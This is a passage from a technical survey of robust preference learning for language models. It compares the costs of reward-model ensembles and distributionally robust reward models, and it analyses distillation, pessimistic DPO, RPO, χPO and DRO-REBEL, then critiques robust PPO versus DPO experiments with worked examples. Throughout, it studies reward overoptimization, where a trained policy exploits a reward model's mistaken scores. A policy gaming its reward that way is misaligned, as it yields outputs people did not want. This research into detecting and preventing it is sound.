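| Full ensemble | 5 | 70 GB | 5 |
| Full ensemble, different pretraining runs | 5, plus 5 pretraining runs | 70 GB | 5 |
| LoRA adapters | 5 adapters on one network | 14.2 GB | 5 |
| Several heads | 1 | 14 GB | 1 |
| Weight averaging | 5 | 14 GB | 1 |
| Last-layer uncertainty | 1, plus one pass over the data | 14.1 GB | 1 |
| PURM | 1 | 14 GB | 1 |
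| Distributionally robust reward model | 1, plus a small weighting problem per batch | 14 GB | 1 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adapters save much more memory than computation. Each one changes the calculation inside the network, so five scores usually require five passes. Training an adapter requires running the whole network forward and passing gradients back through it, which takes about two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. The last-layer method adds very little computation. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-7B, it needs about 17 million multiplications per response, while one pass over a 300-token response needs about 2 trillion.

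Reward models take up only part of the memory used in reinforcement learning. PPO also needs the policy, a reference policy and a value model, which predicts future reward. Suppose each model has 7 billion parameters, and a model in training needs 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimizer state. PPO takes about 252 GB with one reward model and 308 GB with five, an increase of 22%. DPO takes about 126 GB because it trains one model and keeps one fixed reference policy. These figures leave out the memory for intermediate calculations.

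Computation rises by a similar proportion. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, four additional reward models increase the computation per sampled response by about 40% when PPO uses each response for one update. With four updates, the number Coste and colleagues used, the increase is about 14%. Training a full ensemble takes five times the computation of training a single reward model, but the ensemble increases the computation of the whole process by a smaller proportion. Switching to robust DPO saves more computation than dropping the four extra reward models, because it removes sampling and the value model as well as the reward model.

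The robust methods also require a developer to choose the radius, and the table doesn't include the training this takes. Trying five radii for a robust reward model takes about as much training as a five-member ensemble, although only the chosen model has to stay in memory afterwards.

### The missing direct comparison

None of these studies compares an ensemble with a distributionally robust reward model under the same shift. The "robust reward model" in Sun and colleagues' table is trained on additional constructed comparisons, not on a worst-case mix. AdvPO does use distributionally robust optimization, but its worst case covers scoring heads, and the worst case in Wang, Liu and Blanchet's value-robust method covers scores.

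A fair test would train both kinds of reward model on the same preference comparisons with the same total computation, then evaluate them under two conditions. The first would change the mix of prompts or annotators while keeping responses similar to those in the training data, the shift that worst-case reweighting targets. The second would optimize a policy against each reward model until it produced responses unlike those in the training data, where disagreement among ensemble members can help.

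## Bringing reward-model uncertainty into direct training

Robust DPO does not protect against responses that appear in no comparison, and the two-stage route can lose its protection when reinforcement learning exploits the reward model's errors. Several methods combine the two routes. They train the policy with a supervised loss, as DPO does, but use reward scores or an extra penalty to limit what the policy can learn from the comparisons.

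### Matching the policy to reward scores

Fisch and colleagues train a reward model and then distill it, which means training the policy to reproduce its judgments. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the comparisons.
2. Use it to score both responses in each training pair once, before policy training begins. The pairs need no human labels.
3. Train the policy to minimize the average of

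(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)²,

where m is the policy's implicit reward for y₁ minus its implicit reward for y₂.

In DPO, a single label pushes m toward infinity. Here each pair has a finite target, so training stops widening the gap once it matches the scores. The method also avoids most of the compute and memory use of reinforcement learning, because the policy generates no responses during training and the reward model does not have to stay in memory.

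Fisch and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss gives the same policy as exact reinforcement learning on the same scores. The proof requires finite rewards, an unrestricted policy, and a reference policy that gives every response some probability. Above all, the training pairs must cover every possible response to every prompt.

Real data sets cover far less than this. If the pairs in the running example contain only A and B, any probability for C fits the data equally well, as in DPO. Developers can add pairs that include C and score them with the reward model instead of asking annotators, but the policy then learns the reward model's mistaken score for C.

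Distillation preserves the size of the reward gaps, which GRPO's normalization can erase. It could therefore pass on the protection of robust reward training better than GRPO, although Fisch and colleagues tested it only with ordinary reward models.

### Choosing among several reward models

To allow for errors in the scores, Fisch and colleagues consider a set of reward functions. They look for the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over the reference policy, after subtracting the usual KL penalty. They prove that the solution is the policy with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π) among those optimal for each reward function in the set. This divergence is in the reverse of the usual direction, so it becomes very large when a policy almost never gives a response that the reference policy often gives.

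The theorem holds only if the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. A finite ensemble is not convex, so the step in the proof that swaps the maximum and minimum fails. Suppose two reward models agree on A and B but give C scores of 3 and −1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, applying the theorem gives the optimal policy for the second model, which chooses C 7% of the time. Under the first model, this policy scores lower than the reference policy, so its worst-case value is −0.61. The true optimum chooses C a third of the time, as the reference policy does, and has a value of 0.15.

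Closeness to the reference policy also does not always favor the more cautious model. If the two scores for C were 2 and −3, the theorem's rule would select the first model, and the policy would choose C 60% of the time.

In practice, Fisch and colleagues minimize

(smallest distillation loss over the reward models) + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The reward model that the policy already matches best has the smallest loss, so the caution comes from the second term. Fisch and colleagues choose the reward model separately for each small batch, which lets the policy follow different models on different prompts.

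Pessimistic DPO applies the same penalty without a reward model by adding it to the ordinary DPO loss. Suppose a single annotator preferred A to B, the reference policy is uniform over A, B and C, and β = 1. With γ = 0.01, the largest value Fisch and colleagues used, the best policy gives A about 66.4%, B 0.2% and C 33.3%. Ordinary DPO would push B to zero without determining how the probability is split between A and C. The penalty keeps C at its reference probability for any positive γ.

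### A test with misleading summary lengths

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using the small language model PaLM 2-XS. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons, then used it to relabel the data and to score the final policies. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61% of cases. They built seven training sets of 30,000 comparisons each from the relabeled data, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% across the sets.

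Fisch and colleagues trained the ensemble's five reward models on different subsets of the same data. The longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the subset, so that the models would differ in their sensitivity to length.

The baselines were DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and others developed as a more robust alternative. IPO trains the policy's log-ratio gap toward the same constant on every comparison. This keeps the gap finite, but adding a label that agrees with a ranking can shrink the gap. If annotators prefer a first response to a second and the second to a third, IPO separates the first and third by twice the constant. Adding a comparison in which the first beats the third reduces that separation to 1.33 times the constant. Distillation avoids this problem because its gaps come from a single set of scores.

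The results depended on the direction of the length bias:

- When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distilled method scored higher than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). The ensemble generally did best.
- When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model did best, again significantly better than DPO and IPO.
- Pessimistic DPO had no advantage over the distilled methods, which suggests that the distillation loss mattered more than the penalty.

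The error bars account for the limited number of test examples but not for differences between training runs, which Fisch and colleagues examined only in pilot studies.

The ensemble's success also depended on knowing in advance that length was misleading. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run brought no improvement. Making the ensemble deliberately diverse means training some models on less data. When the longer summary wins only 6,000 of 30,000 comparisons, a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can contain at most 7,500 comparisons.

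On data biased toward short summaries, the policy mostly matched the reward models trained to favor long ones. Fisch and colleagues suggest that this let it avoid the bias in its own training data. The loss may favor these models because the policy's implicit reward gaps all start at zero, which makes the reward model with the smallest score gaps the best match at first. A reward model that favors long summaries would often have a small gap on a pair where the shorter summary is better.

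Most of the advantage disappeared without an artificial bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble method beat DPO in 49.7% of cases and lost in 46.9%. Distillation from one reward model beat DPO in 48.2% of cases and lost in the same share. Against the model before preference training, the ensemble won 65.8% of cases, distillation from one reward model won 65.6% and DPO won 64.2%.

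### Deriving an imitation loss from an adversary

Other researchers had already added an imitation loss to DPO, which raises the probability of the preferred responses directly. Liu and colleagues showed that this loss follows from their adversarial objective, in which the adversary pays for fitting the comparisons poorly. The derivation has three steps:

1. **Swap the maximum and minimum.** The policy now responds to a fixed reward function r. The best response is π_r, and its reward after the KL penalty is β log Z(x).
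2. **Subtract the reward of a baseline response y.** This reward equals β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), so the normalizer cancels. What remains is −β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).
3. **Write everything in terms of the policy.** The reference probability is a constant, and the loss on the comparisons becomes the DPO loss.

The result is

DPO loss − ηβ · (average of log π(y | x) over baseline responses),

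where η is the strength of the adversary. The second term is an imitation loss. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses, training imitates those. If it is the reference policy, the formula becomes pessimistic DPO with γ = ηβ.

This choice again determines how much probability the policy gives C. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B and β = 1, imitating the preferred responses gives A 80%, B 20% and C nothing, for any positive η. That is the right decision if C's true reward is −1, but it prevents the policy from benefiting if the true reward is 3.

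Imitating preferred responses does not keep the gap finite when each pair has a single label. If one annotator preferred A to B, the best policy always chooses A, so B's probability still goes to zero. But A can no longer lose probability to C. Liu and colleagues report that the method, RPO, greatly reduced the fall in preferred responses' probability. They also report that it beat DPO on the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks when they applied it to the training recipes of two Zephyr chat models.

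The guarantee for the adversarial objective also holds for RPO if the swap in the first step is valid, as it is when the reward class is convex, and if the comparisons cover both the baseline and the policy the developer hopes to match.

### A stronger penalty on rare responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that the imitation loss can fail without convexity. Their example has one prompt and four responses. With 100 comparisons, it looks like this:

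| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Common, bad | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The model can represent only these two reward functions. About 13% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data, so both functions fit equally well and training may pick the wrong one. If it does, DPO's policy with β = 0.1 would choose the rare bad response 60% of the time. Its average reward would be 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26.

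The imitation loss cannot prevent this, because the policies for the two reward functions give the same probabilities to the responses in the data. Averaging the two functions would give both rare responses a reward of 0.5 and remove the incentive, but the model cannot represent the average. A real language model can represent far more than two reward functions, so the example shows that the guarantee has a gap, but not how often the imitation loss fails in practice.

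Huang and colleagues instead change the penalty. Their method, χPO, derives a direct loss as DPO does, but starts from a penalty equal to the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. Writing z for π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the implicit reward changes from β log z to

β(z + log z).

The loss also clips the gap between the two implicit rewards, so a single label cannot push it to infinity.

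The additional z strongly penalizes a policy for multiplying the probability of a rare response. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with about exp(R/β) under a KL penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and 22,000. In the four-response example, χPO's policy chooses the rare bad response only 3% of the time and earns 0.47. A larger β also helps DPO, but DPO earns only 0.42 even at the best β, about 0.22.

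The chi-squared divergence is a natural penalty because it limits how far errors in the reward can spread. Suppose the estimated reward gaps have a mean squared error of ε² on pairs of responses from the reference policy. If the first response in each pair comes from another policy π instead, the average error is at most ε√C, where

C = average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from π.

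C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so the penalty charges a policy for the errors it might exploit.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy depends on C for that policy. For DPO, the number depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. Even χPO's guarantee can be very weak for language models. If a policy always gives the same response, its C is one divided by that response's reference probability, so C is extremely large for a typical long answer. The guarantee is more useful for policies that shift probability moderately among many responses.

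The theorem also assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy and that implicit reward gaps are bounded for all responses, including those absent from the data. The clipping in the loss affects only the compared pairs. If annotators compare only A and B, χPO's loss constrains the probability of C no more than DPO's does. The theorem's sampling assumption rules out this case, because a uniform reference policy would produce C a third of the time.

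Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a language model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates against a fixed baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
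| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings (β = 0.05 and one pass), the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. The main benefit of χPO is that poor settings do much less damage. Part of this benefit is unsurprising, because χPO has a stronger penalty than DPO at the same β.

### Robust regression on fresh responses

The methods so far guard against errors on poorly covered responses, but they do not train against a worst-case mix of data. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, add such a worst case to regression on reward differences. They build on REBEL, an earlier method that works in rounds:

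1. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The policy trains on a squared loss like the one used in distillation, with one difference: the log-ratios measure the policy's change since the start of the round instead of its distance from the reference policy.

The robust version, DRO-REBEL, minimizes the largest average loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared set of distributions centered on the data from each round. The Wasserstein and KL versions work like WDPO and KLDPO. The chi-squared version solves for a threshold u and gives weight only to pairs with losses above it.

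The formula for the chi-squared version contains an error. For losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ and a radius ρ, the robust loss should be the minimum over u of

u + √(1 + ρ) · √(average of max(ℓᵢ − u, 0)²).

Sahu and Wells use √(2ρ) instead of √(1 + ρ). When the radius ρ is below 0.5, their version has no minimum because lowering u always reduces it. When ρ is larger, their version is equivalent to using √(1 + ρ) with a radius of 2ρ − 1.

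Sahu and Wells's main theoretical result is that the squared error between the estimated policy parameters and the robust optimum shrinks roughly as d/n for Wasserstein and KL sets, where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs per round. The proof assumes that policies and rewards are linear in the features. Earlier guarantees for WDPO and KLDPO give only the slower rate √(d/n). With 1,000 features and 100,000 pairs, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. For chi-squared sets, Sahu and Wells prove only the slower rate and conjecture the faster one.

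These results require strong coverage, meaning that in every round the response pairs must differ in every feature direction under every distribution in the ambiguity set. This may become harder as training makes the policy's responses more alike.

Sahu and Wells trained two Llama models on responses scored by the ArmoRM reward model, then tested them on human comparisons from HH-RLHF. The table shows how often the trained policy favored the human-preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference policy did.

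| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| WDPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The best robust versions add 2.0 to 2.5 points to DPO and 3.0 to 3.5 points to REBEL, and each score has a reported uncertainty of 1.1 to 1.6 points. REBEL also receives more information than DPO, since it learns from the size of the score difference as well as from which response won. In a separate test modeled on the emotion experiment for KLDPO and WDPO, the chi-squared version had the most stable reward. But the HH-RLHF score, like preference accuracy, would not reveal a policy that mostly produces something like C.

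Worst-case weighting can speed up the move toward C. At the start of a round, a pair's loss is the square of its score gap. If C has a mistaken score of 3, the losses are 1.9 for A and B, 2.6 for A and C, and 9 for B and C, so the two pairs that include C get the most weight. A flexible policy would eventually match all three gaps, making every loss zero and the weights irrelevant.

Repeated rounds make the problem worse because each one starts from the latest policy. If each round fits the scores exactly at a strength equivalent to β = 1, the policy chooses C 80% of the time after one round and 96% after two. Only a better reward model, early stopping or a penalty tied to the original reference policy would stop this.

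### Combining the protections

The losses in pessimistic DPO, RPO and χPO, even with their penalties, do not account for differences between the collected labels and future users' preferences, such as when 80% of the labels favor A but only 70% of future users do. DRO-REBEL can give more weight to neglected kinds of prompts, but it relies on the reward model to represent future users' preferences.

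A developer could combine the two kinds of protection by training a distributionally robust reward model, distilling it, and adding the penalty from pessimistic DPO. In the running example, a radius of 0.1 would reduce the gap between A and B to 0.85, and a small penalty would hold C at its reference probability. If the distillation pairs contained only A and B, the policy would give A about 47%, B 20% and C 33%. This protects against both a shift in preferences and a mistaken score for C, but it also means the policy chooses C a third of the time even if C is harmful. Lowering that figure would require evidence about C, from annotators or from a reward model that generalizes well.

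## Robust PPO and robust DPO in the same study

Mandal and colleagues trained policies by both routes, using a total-variation set to define the worst case in each. In the two-stage route, they ran robust PPO against a robust reward model, with the same radius for both. In the direct route, they ran robust DPO. The results don't show which route is better, because the policies trained on very different amounts of data and the scores don't depend on anything the policies write.

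### Results for both models

Each test consists of labeled comparisons, and the score is the percentage that the policy ranks correctly. The in-distribution test uses held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback, which is also the source of the training data. The out-of-distribution tests are MT-Bench and HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The Gemma-2B scores are averages over repeated runs.

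| Radius (Gemma-2B) | PPO: Unified-Feedback | PPO: HHH | PPO: MT-Bench | DPO: Unified-Feedback | DPO: HHH | DPO: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 59.8 | 66.9 | 59.9 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 61.6 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 59.5 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 59.9 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 60.3 | 67.9 | 59.4 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
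| 0.8 | 60.2 | 66.7 | 59.6 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 59.8 | 66.4 | 59.6 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The Mistral-7B scores come from single runs.

| Radius (Mistral-7B) | PPO: Unified-Feedback | PPO: HHH | PPO: MT-Bench | DPO: Unified-Feedback | DPO: HHH | DPO: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 36.8 | 42.1 | 31.3 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 48.4 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
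| 0.2 | 49.6 | 52.3 | 57.0 | 70.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| 0.4 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 44.3 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 | 28.1 | 72.2 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| 0.8 | 47.8 | 51.9 | 54.0 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| 1.0 | 37.5 | 44.0 | 32.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

On Gemma, robust PPO improves the out-of-distribution scores most at radius 0.1, by 1.2 points on HHH and 1.7 on MT-Bench. Both gains are about two standard errors or less, and they are the largest across six radii. At every other radius, all three scores stay within a point of ordinary PPO. Robust DPO gains 1.4 points on HHH at radius 0.8 and 3.3 on MT-Bench at radius 0.4.

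The gains for DPO on Mistral are larger, at 5.1 points on HHH and 5.5 on MT-Bench. Each radius has only one run, but all three scores rise with every increase in radius up to 0.4, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

HHH is a small test, though, apparently with 216 comparisons, since the single-run scores are all multiples of 1/216. Mistral's gain is then 11 more correct rankings, and the best HHH gains on Gemma are about three for DPO and two or three for PPO. The reported standard errors include variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from testing on a small sample of comparisons.

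PPO on Mistral seems to have gone wrong. The ordinary PPO policy scores below 50% on all three tests, while ordinary DPO on the same base model scores between 67% and 76%. The robust scores also vary erratically with the radius, with MT-Bench falling from 57 to 28 between radii 0.2 and 0.6 and then recovering to 54. The 15-point gain on HHH at radius 0.1 therefore shows little about protection against distribution shift.

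It is also unclear how much the test data differed from the training data. On Gemma, both ordinary policies do at least as well on the out-of-distribution tests as on Unified-Feedback. Those tests may be easier, but the training data also included HH-RLHF, which comes from the same company as HHH. When Mandal and colleagues left HH-RLHF out, the ordinary reward model's HHH score fell from 83.3 to 78.2.

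### What the rankings measure

For RewardBench, Mandal and colleagues count a comparison as correct if the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They do not state the rule for the other three tests, but it is probably the same, because those tests also use given pairs of responses.

Like preference accuracy, this score cannot detect overoptimization in generated text, because a policy can rank response A above response B and still nearly always produce a third response, C.

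The rankings also depend heavily on the reference policy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that a policy ranks a pair correctly only if its implicit reward gap reaches β · c, where

c = log(π_ref(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)).

Suppose the preferred response is longer and c is 50, which happens with about 50 extra tokens if each lowers the log-probability by 1. With β = 0.1, the gap must reach 5 for the policy to rank the pair correctly, which corresponds to a 99.3% chance that an annotator prefers the longer response. If annotators split 80 to 20, the best gap is 1.39, so even a perfectly trained DPO policy ranks the pair incorrectly.

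This effect is large in practice. Four chat models with 7 billion parameters tested by Chen and colleagues ranked only 40% to 42% of comparisons correctly. Adjusting the probabilities for length raised their accuracy to 53% or 54%.

The RewardBench results for Gemma suggest that the ordinary PPO and ordinary DPO policies got most of their rankings from the original model. PPO trained on 5,000 comparisons and DPO on 20,000, yet their scores differ by only 2.5 points per subset on average. Scores across the benchmark's 23 subsets range from 6% to 99%. The results do not include the original model's scores, so they don't show how much either kind of training changed the scores.

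Robust training raises the RewardBench average from 48.7 to 52.3 for PPO at radius 0.1 and from 50.3 to 57.0 for DPO at radius 1. Both gains come mostly from mathematics, where PPO rises from 14% to 38% and DPO from 13% to 52%. Since guessing would score 50%, a surface feature such as length may explain much of the change, as with the reward models.

### Gains without a shift

Robust DPO also scores higher than ordinary DPO on Unified-Feedback, where there is no shift, by up to 3.6 points for Gemma and 2.7 for Mistral. Protection against shift cannot explain these gains. Ordinary DPO already minimizes the average loss on the training distribution, so a robust loss should do no better there if both methods finish training and the score reflects the loss.

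At radius 1, Gemma has its best DPO score on Unified-Feedback and its worst on HHH, where it scores 4.7 points below ordinary DPO. A method that mainly protected against distribution shift would show the opposite pattern.

Robust DPO's gain may come from concentrating on hard examples. Each processor handled eight comparisons at a time. If the weights were computed within each group of eight, a radius of 0.8 gave the hardest comparison 92.5% of the weight, and a radius of 1 gave it all the weight. Focusing on poorly fitted comparisons may move the policy further from the reference policy in a single pass through the data. Ordinary DPO might achieve the same gain with more passes, a higher learning rate or a smaller β, but Mandal and colleagues did not test this.

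Moving further from the reference policy can raise ranking accuracy while making the responses worse. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked incorrectly. They also measured win rate by having GPT-4 compare 500 of the policy's responses with those of a baseline. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together near the reference policy, but further away accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Robust DPO's responses could therefore be better or worse, even though its ranking accuracy is higher.

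### Whether robust DPO does better out of distribution

Mandal and colleagues conclude that robust DPO outperforms robust PPO on out-of-distribution data. The Gemma scores support this at every radius except 1, where PPO does better on HHH. But most of DPO's lead on HHH was there before either method was made robust. Ordinary DPO leads ordinary PPO by 2.3 points, and the best robust DPO leads the best robust PPO by 2.5. On MT-Bench, the lead grows from 1.2 points to 2.8, but both robust scores have standard errors of about 1 point.

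The amount of data could explain the original lead. The DPO policy trained on 400,000 comparisons, while PPO used prompts from only 5,000. PPO's reward model also learned from 400,000 comparisons, so the two-stage method had as much preference data as DPO but far fewer prompts for training its policy.

DPO and PPO also used different KL penalty strengths (β = 0.1 for DPO and 0.02 for PPO), so they would have produced different policies even with exact training. With an 80 to 20 preference split and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy favors the preferred response by 4^(1/β) to 1, which is about a million to one at β = 0.1 and 10³⁰ to one at β = 0.02. Despite its weaker penalty, PPO may have stayed closer to the reference policy because it trained so briefly.

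The results also don't isolate the effect of either robust stage, because every robust PPO run used a robust reward model with the same radius. The gain at radius 0.1 could come from the reward model, the reweighted prompts or both. If the robust reward model hurt performance, it could hide a benefit from reweighting.

PPO may have been too brief for either stage to matter much. Over five runs, Gemma reward models at radius 1 were no better than chance on RewardBench, but policies trained at that radius scored within half a point of ordinary PPO on all three tests. Unless those policies used one of the better reward models, their results barely depended on the reward model's quality.

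### Training times

On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, Mandal and colleagues needed about 6 hours to train the Gemma reward model, 10 minutes for PPO and 5 hours for DPO. That makes 6 hours 10 minutes for the two-stage route, but the comparison is uneven:

- PPO on all 400,000 prompts would take about 13 hours at the same speed, for a total of 19 hours.
- DPO on 5,000 comparisons would take less than 4 minutes.
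- The reward model made two passes through the data and DPO only one. Dropping the second pass would save about 3 hours.

A developer who wants to try another KL strength can reuse the reward model and repeat only the PPO run, but with DPO they have to repeat the whole training run.

Per prompt, PPO took about 2.7 times as long as DPO. Jin and colleagues found a similar ratio with Llama3-8B on mathematics: on the same hardware, PPO took 6 hours 58 minutes and DPO took 2 hours 7 minutes. These figures do not compare the methods at equal response quality, so they do not show which method reaches a given quality in less time.

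### Other studies that come close

Sahu and Wells also tested robust versions of both approaches under the same shift, and their reward-based method, REBEL, performed better. But they gave REBEL the reward function directly, so they never trained a robust reward model, and REBEL had more information to learn from than DPO. In both studies, the better-performing method had an advantage unrelated to the robust loss.

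Most of REBEL's lead also exists without the robust loss. In the HH-RLHF test, it led by 1.7 to 2.1 points with ordinary losses and by 1.9 to 2.7 points when both methods used the same kind of robust loss.

Two other experiments in the study scored generated responses. One used 64 prompts and a reward for emotional tone, and the other used 128 prompts and the ArmoRM reward model. Robust REBEL did better than robust DPO in both. However, the models that scored the test responses had also supplied the training signal, so one could not tell from these scores whether a policy had learned to exploit those models' errors.

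Jin and colleagues checked generated answers to mathematics and science questions, which is a much better test, but they made only PPO robust, not DPO. On GSM8K, grade-school problems close to the training data, their two robust versions of PPO scored 77.4% and 77.0%, against 73.2% for ordinary PPO and 73.9% for ordinary DPO. On the harder MATH-500 problems, both robust versions scored below ordinary PPO and DPO. The robust loss therefore helped where there was little distribution shift, as it did for robust DPO on Unified-Feedback. Each result comes from a single run.

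### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would train every policy from the same model on the same comparisons and prompts. It needs at least seven combinations:

| Reward model | Policy training |
|---|---|
| None | Ordinary DPO |
| None | Robust DPO |
| Ordinary | Ordinary PPO |
| Robust | Ordinary PPO |
| Ordinary | Robust PPO |
| Robust | Robust PPO |
| Ensemble of five | Ordinary PPO |

The four combinations with a single reward model would show what each robust stage contributes and whether the two work better together. Jian and Yang tested the parts of TPO separately in much the same way. The ensemble would show whether a developer could get the same benefit without a robust loss.

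The distribution shift has to lower the ordinary policies' scores, or the robust methods have no loss to prevent. One way to create a shift is to hold out some topics and some groups of annotators, then test on the held-out topics and annotators separately. Researchers should choose the robustness radius using a different shift from the one in the final test, because developers rarely know the real shift in advance.

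The ordinary methods in the comparison need as much tuning as the robust ones. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, find that successful optimization predicts performance better than choices that change the objective's solution. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the reference policy would also show whether a robust loss does more than move the policy further from the reference.

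The final scores should come from responses the policies generate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both human preferences and how common each response is. The judges could be people from the groups held out of training, or a reward model that was not used in training and comes from a different model family. Judging responses at several points during training would show when overoptimization begins.

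The test also needs enough prompts to detect small differences in win rate. With 2,500 prompts, a win rate of 52% is two standard errors above an even split, but with only 216, the win rate would have to be about 57% to be that far above. At the speeds Mandal and colleagues report for Gemma, training all seven combinations on 400,000 comparisons would take just under five days per random seed on their machine, not counting any search over radii.
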